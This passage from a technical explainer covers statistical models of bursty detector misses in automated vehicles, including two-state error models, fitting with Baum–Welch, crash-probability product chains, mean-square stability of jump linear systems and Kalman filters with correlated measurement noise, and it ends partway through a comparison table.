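The glare detector from the earlier sections misses 91% of frames in glare and 1% otherwise, and glare is present 10% of the time. Those sections assumed that glare lasts for a whole approach. If it instead comes and goes, lasting 20 frames (two seconds) on average with an average of 180 clear frames in between, then β is 0.05 and α is 0.0056. The miss rate is still 10%, and the persistence is 79%.

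The average burst of misses lasts 4.7 frames, although the glare lasts 20. The detector still finds the obstacle in 9% of the frames in glare, and each of these hits ends a burst. Measured burst lengths can therefore make a condition look much shorter than it is.

### How it differs from a chain of hits and misses

The hit-and-miss chain that Piazzoni and colleagues used has no hidden variable, so the probability of a miss depends only on the latest output. If the chain has the same miss rate and persistence as the glare detector, the probability of a miss after any hit is 2.4%. In the two-state error model, the probability of a miss after the sequence miss, miss, hit is 55%, because the glare is probably still there.

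The autocorrelation shows the same difference. It is 0.77 in both models after one frame, but after ten frames it is 0.07 in the hit-and-miss chain and 0.46 in the two-state error model.

In Gilbert's version, the good state is free of errors, so a miss can occur only in the bad state. The probability of *k* misses in a row is then p · q^(k−1), where *q* is the persistence, as in the hit-and-miss chain. However, the two models give different probabilities for what follows a hit. This difference matters for a car that releases the brake whenever it loses the obstacle, but not for one that brakes fully after one detection.

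### Fitting the model to recordings

The data are sequences of frames in which annotators have marked whether the detector found the object. They don't need to label the glare. These models are usually fitted with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, known in this setting as the Baum–Welch algorithm, which starts from guessed parameters and alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, it calculates the probability that each frame was in the bad state, given the whole recording. With the parameters above, an isolated miss in a long series of hits has only a 3% probability of being in glare, while a single hit with several misses on either side has a probability of more than 99%. In the maximisation step, the algorithm treats these probabilities as fractional counts and re-estimates the parameters:

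```
m_B = Σ P(bad at t), over the misses   /  Σ P(bad at t), over all frames
β   = Σ P(bad at t and good at t+1)    /  Σ P(bad at t)
```

The formulas for the good state are analogous. Each round makes the recorded sequence at least as likely under the model as before, but the algorithm can converge to a local maximum, so analysts run it from several starting points.

Gilbert's own method needs only three numbers: the miss rate *a*, the persistence *b*, and the fraction *c* of "miss, anything, miss" triples in which the middle frame is also a miss. For an error-free good state,

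```
1 − β = (a·c − b²) / (2·a·c − b·(a + c))
```

If *a* is 0.1, *b* is 0.81 and *c* is 0.90, the probability of staying in the bad state is 0.90. But if a short recording contains ten such triples and eight rather than nine have a miss in the middle, *c* falls to 0.80 and the formula gives 1.01, which is impossible for a probability. Gilbert warned that short recordings can produce absurd values, and Haßlinger and Hohlfeld report that the Baum–Welch algorithm handles short recordings better.

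Haßlinger and Hohlfeld also propose a fitting method that puts more emphasis on long stretches. They count the losses in windows of up to 100,000 packets and adjust the parameters until the model reproduces how much the counts vary at each window length. On two recordings of internet traffic, two-state models came fairly close to the measured variation. For a detector, this would be a useful way to check whether a model that fits neighbouring frames also describes the errors over whole minutes.

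### A product chain for the braking example

To compute a crash probability, the engineer combines the error model with the vehicle model. Each state of the resulting product chain is a pair, consisting of the vehicle's state *s* and the condition *c*. If *z* is the detector's output, *π* the controller and *f* the physics, the transition probabilities are

```
P(s′, c′ | s, c) = P(c′ | c) · Σ_z P(z | s, c) · [ s′ = f(s, π(z)) ]
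```

The bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Any memory in the pipeline, such as a tracker's count of consecutive misses, belongs in *s*.

In the braking example, the car is at one of eight distances, from 40 m down to 26 m, and the light is clear or glaring. With two final states, "braking in time" and "crash", the product chain has 18 states. A hit leads to "braking in time". After a miss, the car moves 2 m closer and the light may change, with the following joint probabilities:

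| | Miss, then clear | Miss, then glare |
|---|---|---|
| From clear | 0.0099 | 0.00006 |
| From glare | 0.0455 | 0.8645 |

*ARQ with Cumulative Feedback to Compensate for Burst Errors* (2018) uses matrices of this kind for data transmission, one for each possible outcome. Multiplying the starting probabilities, 90% clear and 10% glare, by the miss matrix eight times gives the probability of a crash. The car has still not detected the obstacle in 10% of approaches after one frame, 7.9% after two, 5.9% after four and 3.3% after eight.

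The resulting crash probability lies between the 1.9% from a hit-and-miss chain with the same persistence and the 4.7% from glare that never lifts during an approach. Almost all of the risk comes from approaches that begin in glare, which have a 33% chance of crashing, compared with about one in 47,000 for those whose first frame is clear.

A real vehicle model has many more states, but existing software can handle the calculation. In *Marimba*, Hernández, Eder and colleagues (2015) present a model checker that turns a hidden Markov model into an ordinary Markov chain and checks its properties. They tried it on a model trained on 50 trials in which a robot handed an object to a person. The robot's finger sensors could give 56,404 different readings, too many for the calculation to be practical, so the researchers grouped them into 13 classes. A perception network with many possible outputs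 would probably need similar grouping.

The same kind of product can help during a drive, when the software sees only the outputs. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, van der Maas and Junges (2025) describe a car whose sensor recognises a dry road but cannot distinguish ice from having left the road. After the readings "dry, icy, icy", the probability that the car has left the road is 13/22, or 59%. They build small programs that raise an alarm whenever this kind of probability exceeds a threshold, and verify them for every possible sequence of readings up to a fixed length. Calculating the probability for one sequence is easy, but they prove that finding the most dangerous sequence is NP-hard, so an efficient method for all models probably doesn't exist.

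### When bursts do not end at a constant rate

In the two-state error model, glare that has lasted ten seconds is as likely to end in the next frame as glare that has just begun. The length of a stay in the bad state therefore follows a geometric distribution, in which one frame is always the most likely length. A semi-Markov model removes this restriction by drawing the length of each stay from any chosen distribution.

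The choice can decide the result. Suppose every frame in the bad state is a miss and none in the good state is, so each stay is one burst. A burst of *L* frames contains L − 7 positions from which eight consecutive misses follow, provided *L* is at least eight. For an approach that begins at a random moment, the crash probability is therefore

```
p · (average of max(L − 7, 0)) / (average of L)
```

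All three rows of the table below have a miss rate of 10%, an average burst of five frames and a persistence of 80%.

| Burst lengths | Crash probability |
|---|---|
| Always 5 frames | 0% |
| Geometric, averaging 5 frames | 2.1% |
| 2 frames in 90% of bursts, 32 frames in the rest | 5.0% |

These detectors have the same persistence and miss rate, but an engineer who fits a geometric distribution to the detector in the last row would underestimate the risk by more than half. A histogram of burst lengths would reveal the problem if the recording contained enough long bursts. The 38-frame miss that Kaul and colleagues chose as an illustration would have a probability of one in 3,900 under a geometric distribution with a mean of five frames.

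An ordinary product chain can still represent a semi-Markov condition if the engineer divides the bad state into stages. In the Fritchman model, which *Optimal Streaming Codes for Channels with Burst and Arbitrary Erasures* (2018) describes for radio links, the channel passes through several bad states in a row before it recovers. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) gives every bad state the same probability of ending, so very short stays become rare. For the glare detector, two stages averaging ten frames each would lower the crash probability only from 3.3% to 3.1%. The shape of the duration distribution matters less because the glare usually outlasts the eight frames.

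*Simulation of the Effect of Correlated Packet Loss for sUAS Platforms* (2023) simulated a drone that lost radio packets in bursts of fixed length. An autopilot had to fly a circle while receiving ten control packets a second. Scattered single losses had little effect on the path until half of all packets were missing, but longer bursts increased the deviation immediately. When people steered the drone through an obstacle course, losing five or ten video packets in a row led to more collisions than losing as many control packets. Each result is an average of only five flights.

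### Conditions that depend on the vehicle's state

The switching probabilities can vary. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models a car that sometimes overlooks a hazard for a while. The hazard may then disappear, the car may detect it late, or the two may collide. The typical length of the perception failure depends on the car's location and speed. In the paper's example, it is 0.8 seconds for a car driving fast between intersections and 2.9 seconds for one driving slowly through an intersection.

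Listo Zec, Mohammadiha and Schliep, in *Statistical Sensor Modelling for Autonomous Driving Using Autoregressive Input-Output HMMs*, go further for errors in measured position. Their hidden Markov model has four conditions, and five measured features *x*, including the car's speed and the length of the tracked object, influence both the switching and the errors:

```
P(condition j now | condition i before)  =  exp(w_ij · x) / Σ_l exp(w_il · x)
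average error in condition i             =  μ_i · (1 + a_i · x + b_i · previous error)
```

The second line makes the model autoregressive, so the previous error affects the next one directly, even when the condition is known. A plain hidden Markov model can't represent an estimate that drifts slowly away from the truth, because it draws a fresh error in every frame.

They fitted the model to about 12,000 objects tracked by a Volvo camera-and-radar system, using a lidar as the reference, and tested it on about 2,000 more. They compared simulated and real errors using a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The plain model reproduced the overall distribution of errors almost as well as the full one (a distance of 0.14 against 0.13), but it was much worse at reproducing the change in error from one frame to the next (0.27 against 0.15). A simulated sensor can therefore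 closely match the overall distribution of real errors while misrepresenting how those errors change over time.

The evidence for letting *x* influence the switching is weaker. A version with the same autoregressive term but constant switching probabilities reproduced the frame-to-frame changes even better (0.11) and gave the real data a higher likelihood, although it matched the overall distribution worse (0.24).

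Later sensor models replace the hidden conditions with neural networks. According to the review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), recurrent generative networks reproduced errors over time better than the model of Listo Zec and colleagues. Engineers can run such a network in a simulator, but it has no short list of conditions from which to build a product chain. Estimating a crash probability of one in a million by simulation would take many millions of runs.

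### Scenarios in any order

An engineer who can name the conditions but does not know how often they change can analyze the worst case over all possible orders of conditions instead of using switching probabilities. Watson and colleagues do this in their scenario-based compositional verification. A scenario is one condition that lasts for a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario, a model checker calculates a summary that lists the probability of failure and the probability of ending in each other state, for every starting state.

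Summaries can be joined by matrix multiplication. If *A* contains the probabilities of reaching each safe state and *b* the probabilities of failure, two scenarios in a row have the summary

```
( A₁ · A₂ ,  b₁ + A₁ · b₂ )
```

The aircraft guided by TaxiNet can fail during the first scenario or, if it survives that, during the second. The table gives the highest failure probability over 40 steps for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting in the central strip, pointing straight ahead.

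| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Drawn anew at every step | Drawn anew at every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the pooled model, which ignores how long each lighting condition lasts. It overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. If half the runs were entirely bright and half entirely dark, the average risk would be 29%, close to the pooled figure. So pooling here mainly hides which runs are dangerous. It distorts the average far more in the braking example, where a crash takes eight misses.

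Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions from which the probability of failure in each scenario is at most *ε*. If the aircraft survives a scenario, its new distribution must also be in the set. The probability of failure over *k* scenarios, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. For bright and dark taxiing, they prove this with *ε* = 30.6%, which limits the probability of failure to 52% over two scenarios and 84% over five.

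Their other case study is a simulated model racing car with lidar, and its scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight sections. On straight sections alone, the car never fails, however long the track. On tracks made of right turns and straights, the failure probability is at most 13% per section. This compounds to a limit of 43% over four sections, while the calculated probability for four right turns from a good starting position is 6.9%. Including left turns raises the limit per section to 74%. The rule is correct but loose, and Watson and colleagues advise against taking the probabilities literally because both vehicle models are highly simplified.

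For braking, the worst order is glare in all eight frames, which gives the same 47% as the widened intervals in the previous section. The two-state error model gives 3.3% because it includes an estimate of how often glare occurs. The method also assumes that conditions change abruptly, so it does not cover dusk, when the light fades gradually.

### Hidden conditions in neural network errors

The chains by Piazzoni and colleagues and the model by Samal and colleagues describe missed detections. More recent work has fitted models with a hidden condition to the next stage of the software, which predicts where other road users will go. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) analysed two neural networks on three driving datasets and found that a hidden Markov model with two conditions, low error and high error, fitted best in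 every case.

The conditions lasted much longer in some kinds of traffic than in others. The probability of switching from one step to the next was 0.15 for cars following one another on a highway, 0.32 in stop-and-go traffic, 0.50 at junctions with traffic lights and 0.91 in areas with many pedestrians. Guo and Su describe the high-error condition as one that persists over several steps, which matches the highway result. But when the switching probability is above one half, as in the pedestrian areas, a large error makes another one at the next step less likely than usual. The two conditions also overlapped heavily in those areas, so the switching found there may be ordinary noise.

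Guo and Su use the fitted model to detect when a network has entered unfamiliar surroundings. Their method compares pairs of consecutive errors with the pairs in the training data, so, unlike the model check by Peper and colleagues, it can detect a change in the order of errors. On the highway data, it scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.74 for the better of two methods that look at single errors. The method would be harder to apply to obstacle detection. A prediction can be checked a few seconds later, when the other car has moved, but a car that has missed an obstacle gets no such feedback.

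A model in a traffic simulator can calculate occlusion from vehicle positions instead of treating it as a hidden condition and estimating it from misses. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) presents MIDAR, a model trained to imitate a lidar detector inside such a simulator. When a car follows a truck or a bus, MIDAR leaves a lasting gap where the traffic ahead is hidden. A simpler model that drops vehicles at random, with the same average rate at each distance, scatters the gaps. In a simulation where traffic lights relied on these cars' detections, the lasting gaps caused the controller to underestimate delays, while the scattered gaps did less harm.

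### How much the answer depends on the fit

Hits and misses alone don't determine what the hidden condition is. LNTwww describes McCullough's variant of the Gilbert–Elliott model, in which the state can change only immediately after an error. Every Gilbert–Elliott model has a McCullough model that produces errors with exactly the same statistics. For example, a Gilbert–Elliott model with error probabilities of 1% and 40% in its two states is equivalent to a McCullough model with probabilities of 1.9% and 46%.

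Both models predict the same crash probability for the system that produced the data, but their predictions can differ once an engineer changes that system. For example, a better detector makes fewer errors in the bad state, so the bad periods become longer if the state can end only after an error. Their length doesn't change if the state ends independently of errors, as when the sun moves behind a building and the glare stops. Choosing between the models requires knowledge of the physical cause, which data on hits and misses can't provide, however much is collected.

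A fitted model also has no state for a condition that the recording does not contain. If glare lasted 20 frames on average and was present 1% of the time, a 1,000-frame recording would have a 60% chance of containing none. Yet this glare alone would cause a crash in 0.33% of approaches.

Small changes in persistence have large effects, even for a condition that occurs in the data. The table shows the probability that an approach starts with an unbroken run of misses, given a 10% miss rate and either a hit-and-miss chain or a two-state error model whose good state is error-free.

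| Misses needed for a crash | Persistence 0.8 | Persistence 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1% | 4.8% | 2.3 |
| 14 | 0.55% | 2.5% | 4.6 |
| 24 | 0.06% | 0.89% | 15 |

The ratio is (0.9/0.8)^(k−1) for *k* misses, so it grows with each additional miss that a crash requires. If a crash requires eight misses, the 71% to 87% interval for persistence from the previous section corresponds to a crash probability between 0.9% and 3.8%, even if the miss rate is known exactly.

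The effect is smaller if the run of misses can begin at any time. In the scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 14 consecutive misses cause a crash, so the product chain needs a counter for them. With 55 frames per approach and a miss rate of 6.7%, raising the persistence from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the crash probability from 3.4% to 8.6%, a factor of 2.5 instead of 4.6. The increase is smaller because, at a fixed miss rate, bursts that last twice as long start half as often.

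## Stability when misses follow a Markov chain

Braking for an obstacle takes seconds, so its outcome depends on a handful of frames. Keeping a lane or following another car can go on for hours, during which the controller must repeatedly correct deviations from its target that may grow with every miss. For such tasks, control engineers usually ask whether the squared deviation stays small on average.

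### A system with two modes

Consider a car reversing with a trailer. A rear camera measures the angle between them, and the controller steers to keep it near zero. If the controller does nothing, any small angle grows, because the car pushes the trailer further round. Let x_t be the angle at frame *t*. Near zero, the motion is approximately

```
frame t is a hit     x_{t+1} = a_hit · x_t       (the controller corrects the angle)
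frame t is a miss    x_{t+1} = a_miss · x_t      (the angle grows by itself)
```

This is a Markov jump linear system, meaning that the equation is linear in each mode and a Markov chain determines which mode applies. Here the modes are hit and miss. If the state has several variables, a_hit and a_miss become matrices.

The system is mean-square stable if the expected value of x_t² falls to zero from every starting point. Real systems also have noise, and *Infinite-horizon Linear Optimal Control of Markov Jump Systems without Mode Observation* (2015) notes that the expected value of x_t² in a stable system then settles at a fixed value above zero.

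### The test for a single variable

Suppose that the squared angle halves after a hit and grows by half after a miss. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of frames, the expected square changes in each frame by a factor of

```
0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6
```

so the system is stable. This calculation works because an independent miss is equally likely at every angle. With persistent misses, a large angle is a sign of recent misses, which make another miss more likely. The expected square therefore has to be split into H_t, the part from runs in which frame *t* is a hit, and M_t, the part from runs in which it is a miss. For a persistence of 0.8 and the same miss rate of 10%,

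```
H_{t+1} = 0.978 · 0.5 · H_t  +  0.2 · 1.5 · M_t
M_{t+1} = 0.022 · 0.5 · H_t  +  0.8 · 1.5 · M_t
```

The last coefficient is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. M_t therefore grows by at least 20% in every frame, and the expected square grows without limit.

In general, the long-run growth factor is the largest eigenvalue of the four coefficients, and the system is stable if it is below 1. *Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the corresponding eigenvalue test for systems with several variables. For the trailer with a 10% miss rate, the factors are:

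| Persistence | Average burst | Growth factor per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 0.60 |
| 50% | 2 frames | 0.81 |
| 60% | 2.5 frames | 0.93 |
| 70% | 3.3 frames | 1.06 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1.20 |

The system becomes unstable at a persistence of about 65%. Making misses rarer barely raises this limit. It is 66.5% at a miss rate of 1% and can never exceed two thirds, because 2/3 × 1.5 = 1. Reducing the number of bursts without shortening them will therefore not make an unstable system stable.

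These growth rates are much higher than a real trailer's. If a 4 m trailer reverses at 1 m/s and the camera takes ten frames a second, the squared angle grows by about 5% per missed frame. The limit on persistence is then about 95%, which corresponds to bursts of misses averaging two seconds.

A hidden condition can make this test misleading. Suppose a detector misses 60% of frames in glare and none otherwise, glare lasts ten seconds on average, and the overall miss rate is 10%. The persistence is then 59%, and a hit-and-miss chain gives the trailer in the table a growth factor of 0.92, which indicates stability. But in glare, the expected square grows by a factor of 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 per frame, and glare continues into the next frame with probability 0.99. A model that includes glare as a mode gives a growth factor of 1.09, which indicates instability.

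### Cruise control with missed detections

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, apply this theory to a car following another. They model misses as a Markov chain and add Gaussian noise and a bounded bias to the measurements. Their stability test looks for a positive definite matrix P_i for each mode *i* such that

```
Σ_j p_ij · A_iᵀ P_j A_i  −  P_i  <  0      for every mode i
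```

Here A_i describes the car and controller together in mode *i*, and p_ij is the probability of switching from mode *i* to mode *j*. Each mode has its own matrix P_i, which weights the squared deviation. The inequality requires the weighted squared deviation to fall, on average, from every state and in every mode.

For the trailer with a persistence of 60%, weights of 1 for hits and 10 for misses are enough to show stability. Starting from an angle of 1, the expected weighted square falls from 1 to 0.7 after a hit and from 10 to 9.6 after a miss. With a persistence of 80%, no weights can show stability, because the miss mode alone contributes 1.2 times its own weight.

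The inequalities are linear in the unknown matrices, so standard software can solve them quickly. Designing a controller is harder because the inequalities then contain products of the unknown weights and the controller's unknown gains (the numbers by which it multiplies the measured distance and speed errors). Yan and colleagues make the problem linear with a change of variables, but this imposes an extra condition, so the method can miss a controller that would work.

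Their companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, does the same in continuous time, with switching rates per second in place of probabilities per frame. Its cruise controller has to keep a set distance from the car ahead. During a miss, it loses the distance measurement but still has a noisy estimate of the relative speed. In the first two of three simulated scenarios, misses begin at a rate of 0.5 per second and end at a rate of 4 per second, so they last a quarter of a second on average and take up 11% of the time.

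The researchers compared their controller with the widely used intelligent driver model, a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. All four kept the distance stable when the lead car drove at a constant speed. When the lead car's speed varied, the intelligent driver model and the rule-based controller became much less accurate. In the third scenario, the speed also varied, but misses began six times as often and took up 43% of the time. Only the new controller remained stable, and simulations of the others included collisions after about four and seven seconds.

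The third scenario tests more frequent misses, but they still last a quarter of a second on average. The discrete-time simulations by Yan and colleagues don't test long bursts either. Persistence there is 70%, but at 100 steps a second, the average burst lasts only 0.03 seconds. Both averages are below the 0.8 seconds of misses it takes to cause a crash in the braking example.

During a miss, the controller matches the speed of the car ahead, so without noise the distance error levels off instead of growing exponentially like the trailer's angle. Real controllers may be unable to do this, because it requires the relative speed of a car they have just failed to detect. The paper justifies using that speed by assuming that the lead car's speed is constant.

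The controller must also know when a miss is happening, because it uses different gains in each mode. A tracker that has been following a car can register that the car has disappeared from the detections. But if the detector has never found the car, a miss looks the same as an empty road. *State feedback control of Markov jump linear systems with hidden-Markov mode observation* (2015) gives a stability test for controllers that receive only an imperfect signal of the current mode.

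The cruise-control paper lists as a limitation that the switching rates and the noise level must be known in advance, although they can vary with weather, traffic and lighting. Even in constant conditions, they may be hard to measure precisely enough. A recording of 1,000 frames with 100 misses was compatible with a persistence anywhere from 72% to 88%. A system whose squared deviation halves after a hit and grows by a quarter after a miss is stable only if the persistence is below a limit of just under 80%, so such a recording could not show whether the system is stable.

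### Kalman filters that lose measurements

Many vehicles don't act on raw detections but on the output of a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next state from a model of the motion, corrects the prediction when a measurement arrives, and calculates the variance *P* of its own error. For a single variable that grows by a factor *a* per step, with disturbances of variance *Q* and measurement noise of variance *R*,

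```
measurement lost        P_{t+1} = a² · P_t + Q
measurement received    P_{t+1} ≤ a² · R + Q       for any P_t
```

A single measurement thus brings the variance back below a fixed limit, no matter how long the gap before it. In the trailer example, by contrast, a hit only halved the squared angle.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues, in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, studied filters that receive measurements over an unreliable wireless network. Assuming independent losses, they proved that a critical arrival rate exists. For a single variable with *a* > 1, the expected variance stays bounded only if more than 1 − 1/a² of the measurements arrive. With *a* = 1.25, the critical rate is 36%, so the filter can lose just under 64% of its measurements. In their simulation, raising the arrival rate slightly past this threshold reduced the error roughly a thousandfold.

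A simpler filter that always applies the same correction needs more measurements. If it uses the correction that would be best if no measurements were lost, their formula gives a critical arrival rate of 45% for the same system.

Sinopoli and colleagues expected losses in real sensor networks to be correlated in time, and also with the state, for example when a target moves near the edge of the area that the sensors cover. Huang and Dey (2007), in *Stability of Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses*, addressed the correlation in time by using a two-state chain. They looked at the peak variance, which the filter reaches at the end of each gap. A gap lasts at least *k* steps with probability q^(k−1), where *q* is the persistence of losses, and over *k* steps the variance grows by a factor of at least a^(2k). The average peak is therefore finite exactly when

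```
a² · q < 1
```

The overall loss rate does not appear in this condition. When losses are independent, *q* is the loss rate, and this is the condition that Sinopoli and colleagues found. When losses are persistent, the average peak can be infinite at a low loss rate and finite at a higher one. With *a* = 1.25, a filter that loses only 10% of its measurements with a persistence of 80% has an infinite average peak, because 1.5625 × 0.8 = 1.25, which is greater than 1. If it loses 69% of them with a persistence of 60%, the average is finite, even though the loss rate is above the 64% limit for independent losses.

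*Mean square stability for Kalman filtering with Markovian packet losses* (You, Fu and Xie, 2011) extends the condition to many systems with several variables, replacing *a* with the largest eigenvalue of the motion model. It also identifies exceptions in which the frequency of gaps matters. In one, both variables grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, one also changes sign each step, and the sensor measures only their sum. Measurements an even number of steps apart then can't separate the two variables. With a persistence of 40%, the simple condition holds (2.25 × 0.4 = 0.9), but the expected variance is bounded if a loss follows 5% of received measurements and unbounded if a loss follows 10%.

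The test is easy to pass when tracking road users. You et al. apply it to a standard model of a moving target's position, speed and acceleration. The target's position can change quickly but doesn't grow exponentially, so the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the filter is stable for any persistence below 100%. A detector whose gaps averaged a minute and a half would therefore pass, even though a car relying on it would lose track of the surrounding traffic well before such a gap ended.

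All these results assume that the noise in the measurements that arrive is independent from one step to the next. A detector with a lasting position error would violate this assumption.

### Why a stable average does not rule out a crash

The expected square can be very different from the square in a typical run. With a persistence of 0.8, the trailer's expected squared angle after 50 frames is almost 1,800 times its starting value. Almost two thirds of this comes from a single sequence, 50 misses in a row, which has a probability of about one in 560,000. In a typical long run, 90% of frames are hits, and the squared angle shrinks by an average factor of 0.56 per frame. For a related class of systems, *Almost Sure and Moment Exponential Stability of Regime-Switching Jump Diffusions* (2017) proves that if the average is stable, individual runs are too. The trailer shows that the reverse need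 not be true.

A stable average doesn't make a crash unlikely either. With a persistence of 60%, the trailer passes the test, but one run in 357 begins with eight misses, during which the angle grows fivefold. If the trailer jackknifes at four times the starting angle, all of these runs fail, even though the average later declines. A Markov chain also sets no upper limit on the length of a burst, so a long enough drive will contain a burst of any given length unless the system has a separate guarantee against consecutive misses.

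A numerical bound on the expected square, like the one the cruise-control paper derives, gives slightly more information. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that an error exceeds *d* at a given moment is at most the expected square divided by *d*². If a car follows 5 m behind another and its expected squared distance error is 1 m², the probability that the error exceeds 5 m is at most 4% at any given moment. Summing this over the 600 frames of a one-minute drive gives 2,400%, which is above 100% and so doesn't limit the probability that the error exceeds 5 m at some point in the drive.

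Large errors can be common even when the average is finite. Huang and Dey, in *Kalman Filtering with Markovian Packet Losses and Stability Criteria*, show that the probability of a peak variance above a high level *V* falls roughly as

```
V^(−κ)      with κ = ln(1/q) / ln(a²)
```

For *a* = 1.25 and a persistence of 60%, κ is 1.14, so a peak ten times as high is only about 14 times as rare. *Kalman Filtering Over a Packet-Dropping Network* (Shi, Epstein and Murray, 2010) therefore studies the probability that the variance stays below a chosen limit, instead of its average. In this example, 2.8% of gaps last at least eight frames, long enough for the variance to grow at least 35-fold.

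## Filters and trackers when detector errors persist

A Kalman filter can underestimate its error even if it never loses a measurement. A detector that places a car 1 m too far away in one frame will probably place it too far away in the next. If the filter assumes the two errors are independent, its estimated variance shrinks with every frame, but its estimate does not become much more accurate. Trackers must also determine whether an object exists, and most of them assume that misses and false detections are independent from one frame to the next.

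### Where the filter assumes white noise

For a single quantity *x*, such as the distance to a parked van, the filter repeats three steps in every frame:

```
predict    x̂⁻ = a · x̂                     P⁻ = a² · P + Q
weigh      K  = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
correct    x̂  = x̂⁻ + K · (z − x̂⁻)         P  = (1 − K) · P⁻
```

Here x̂ is the estimate, *P* is the error variance the filter computes, and *z* is the new measurement. As before, *a* describes the motion, *Q* is the variance of the disturbances, and *R* is the variance of the measurement noise. The gain *K* determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement.

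The filter assumes white noise, meaning that the noise at one time is uncorrelated with the noise at any other time. The formula for the gain *K* therefore combines the prediction and the measurement as if their errors were unrelated. But the prediction is based on earlier measurements, so if the detector's error persists, the prediction already contains part of it, and agreement between the prediction and the new measurement is weak evidence that either is right.

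The formulas for *P* don't include the measurement *z*, so the reported variance shrinks in the same way whatever the detector reports. Rønning and colleagues changed the settings that determine how much confidence four odometry filters draw from each laser scan. On 22 of 23 tracks, the results were consistent with the added confidence not improving accuracy, because errors shared by the whole scan dominated.

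### A constant distance

Suppose a stationary car measures its distance to a parked van ten times a second, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 1 m. Engineers call noise that is correlated over time coloured noise. In its simplest form, called first-order,

```
v_t = φ · v_{t−1} + ξ_t
```

where v_t is the measurement error and ξ_t is fresh white noise. With φ = 0.9, nine tenths of each error carries over to the next frame.

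Because the distance is constant, the filter simply averages the measurements, and after *n* frames it reports a variance of R/n. The true variance over a long recording is

```
R/n · (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)  =  19 · R/n
```

The reported standard deviation is too small by a factor of √19, or about 4.4. The 19 is the same factor that reduced the effective sample size of correlated frames.

After 100 frames, the filter's computed standard deviation is 10 cm, but the true value is 41 cm. The ratio of 4.1 is slightly below 4.4 because 100 frames is still a fairly short recording. An engineer who allows a margin of three computed standard deviations, or 30 cm, would expect the van to be closer than the margin allows in about one in 740 cases, but this happens in 23% of cases.

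Real perception errors can be much more persistent. Kurtz and Lin (2019), in *Kalman Filtering with Gaussian Processes Measurement Noise*, studied a program that estimates a camera's position from colour and depth images. In the model that best fit its position errors on a recording of a room, the correlation between errors took 135 time steps to fall to 37%. If each step is one frame, φ is 0.993, and a filter that averaged such measurements would report a standard deviation about 16 times too small.

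The damage is smaller when the true quantity changes, because the filter then gives less weight to old measurements. If the distance drifts at random by about 10 cm per frame, the gain settles at 0.1. The filter calculates a standard deviation of 32 cm, but the true standard deviation is 74 cm, 2.3 times as large.

### Modelling the noise

One remedy is to add the detector's current error to the state, so that the filter estimates it together with the distance:

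```
x_{t+1} = a · x_t + w_t          (distance)
v_{t+1} = φ · v_t + ξ_t          (detector error)
z_t     = x_t + v_t              (measurement)
```

All the noise in these equations is white, so the standard formulas apply in matrix form. The filter can partly separate the error from the distance because the error tends to shrink towards zero, while the distance does not.

Bryson and Henrikson (1967), in *Estimation Using Sampled-Data Containing Sequentially Correlated Noise*, credit this approach to Rudolf Kalman and point out a numerical weakness. The measurement is now the sum of two state variables, with no added noise. After each update, the filter's estimate of that sum therefore has zero variance, which makes its covariance matrix (the table of variances and covariances) singular. Rounding errors can then disrupt the calculation, especially if φ is close to 1 and there is little fresh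 noise. Both conditions hold when the time between measurements is short compared with how long the errors last, as with a fast camera.

Their alternative is to remove the old error by subtraction:

```
z_{t+1} − φ · z_t  =  (a − φ) · x_t + w_t + ξ_t
```

For the parked van, the right-hand side is 0.1 · x + ξ_t. The noise ξ_t has variance 0.19 · R, so dividing by 0.1 gives a measurement of the distance with variance 19 · R. Each new frame therefore carries one nineteenth as much information about the distance as a frame with independent error.

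Differencing stores only one earlier measurement and keeps the state small. It requires a special first step because there is nothing to subtract from the first measurement. The disturbance w_t also now affects both the state and the measurement, so the filter has to account for both effects. Kurtz and Lin cite a proof that differencing is theoretically equivalent to adding the noise to the state.

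The numerical problem still concerns tracker designers. In *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking*, Behera and Kenley (2025) rewrote a radar tracker to avoid inverting a matrix that can become nearly singular. The old and new versions agreed to within a millionth with white noise, but the new one had smaller errors in simulation with coloured noise. Behera and Kenley also changed how the tracker matches measurements to targets, so better numerical behaviour may not explain the whole improvement.

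Both remedies require a value for φ, and first-order noise may be too simple a model. Kurtz and Lin allow any pattern of correlation by basing each estimate on a window of recent measurements. In a simulated example with errors correlated over about five steps, a window of two measurements improved the estimate markedly, and a window of five was almost as good as the full history.

### Inflating the covariance

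Engineers often choose the cruder remedy of keeping the white-noise filter and giving it a larger variance. The table compares this remedy with the exact model for detector errors with a standard deviation of 1 m and φ = 0.9. The drifting distance in the table changes by about 10 cm per frame.

| Filter | Parked van after 100 frames: reported / true error | Drifting distance: reported / true error |
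|---|---|---|
| White noise, variance R | 10 / 41 cm | 32 / 74 cm |
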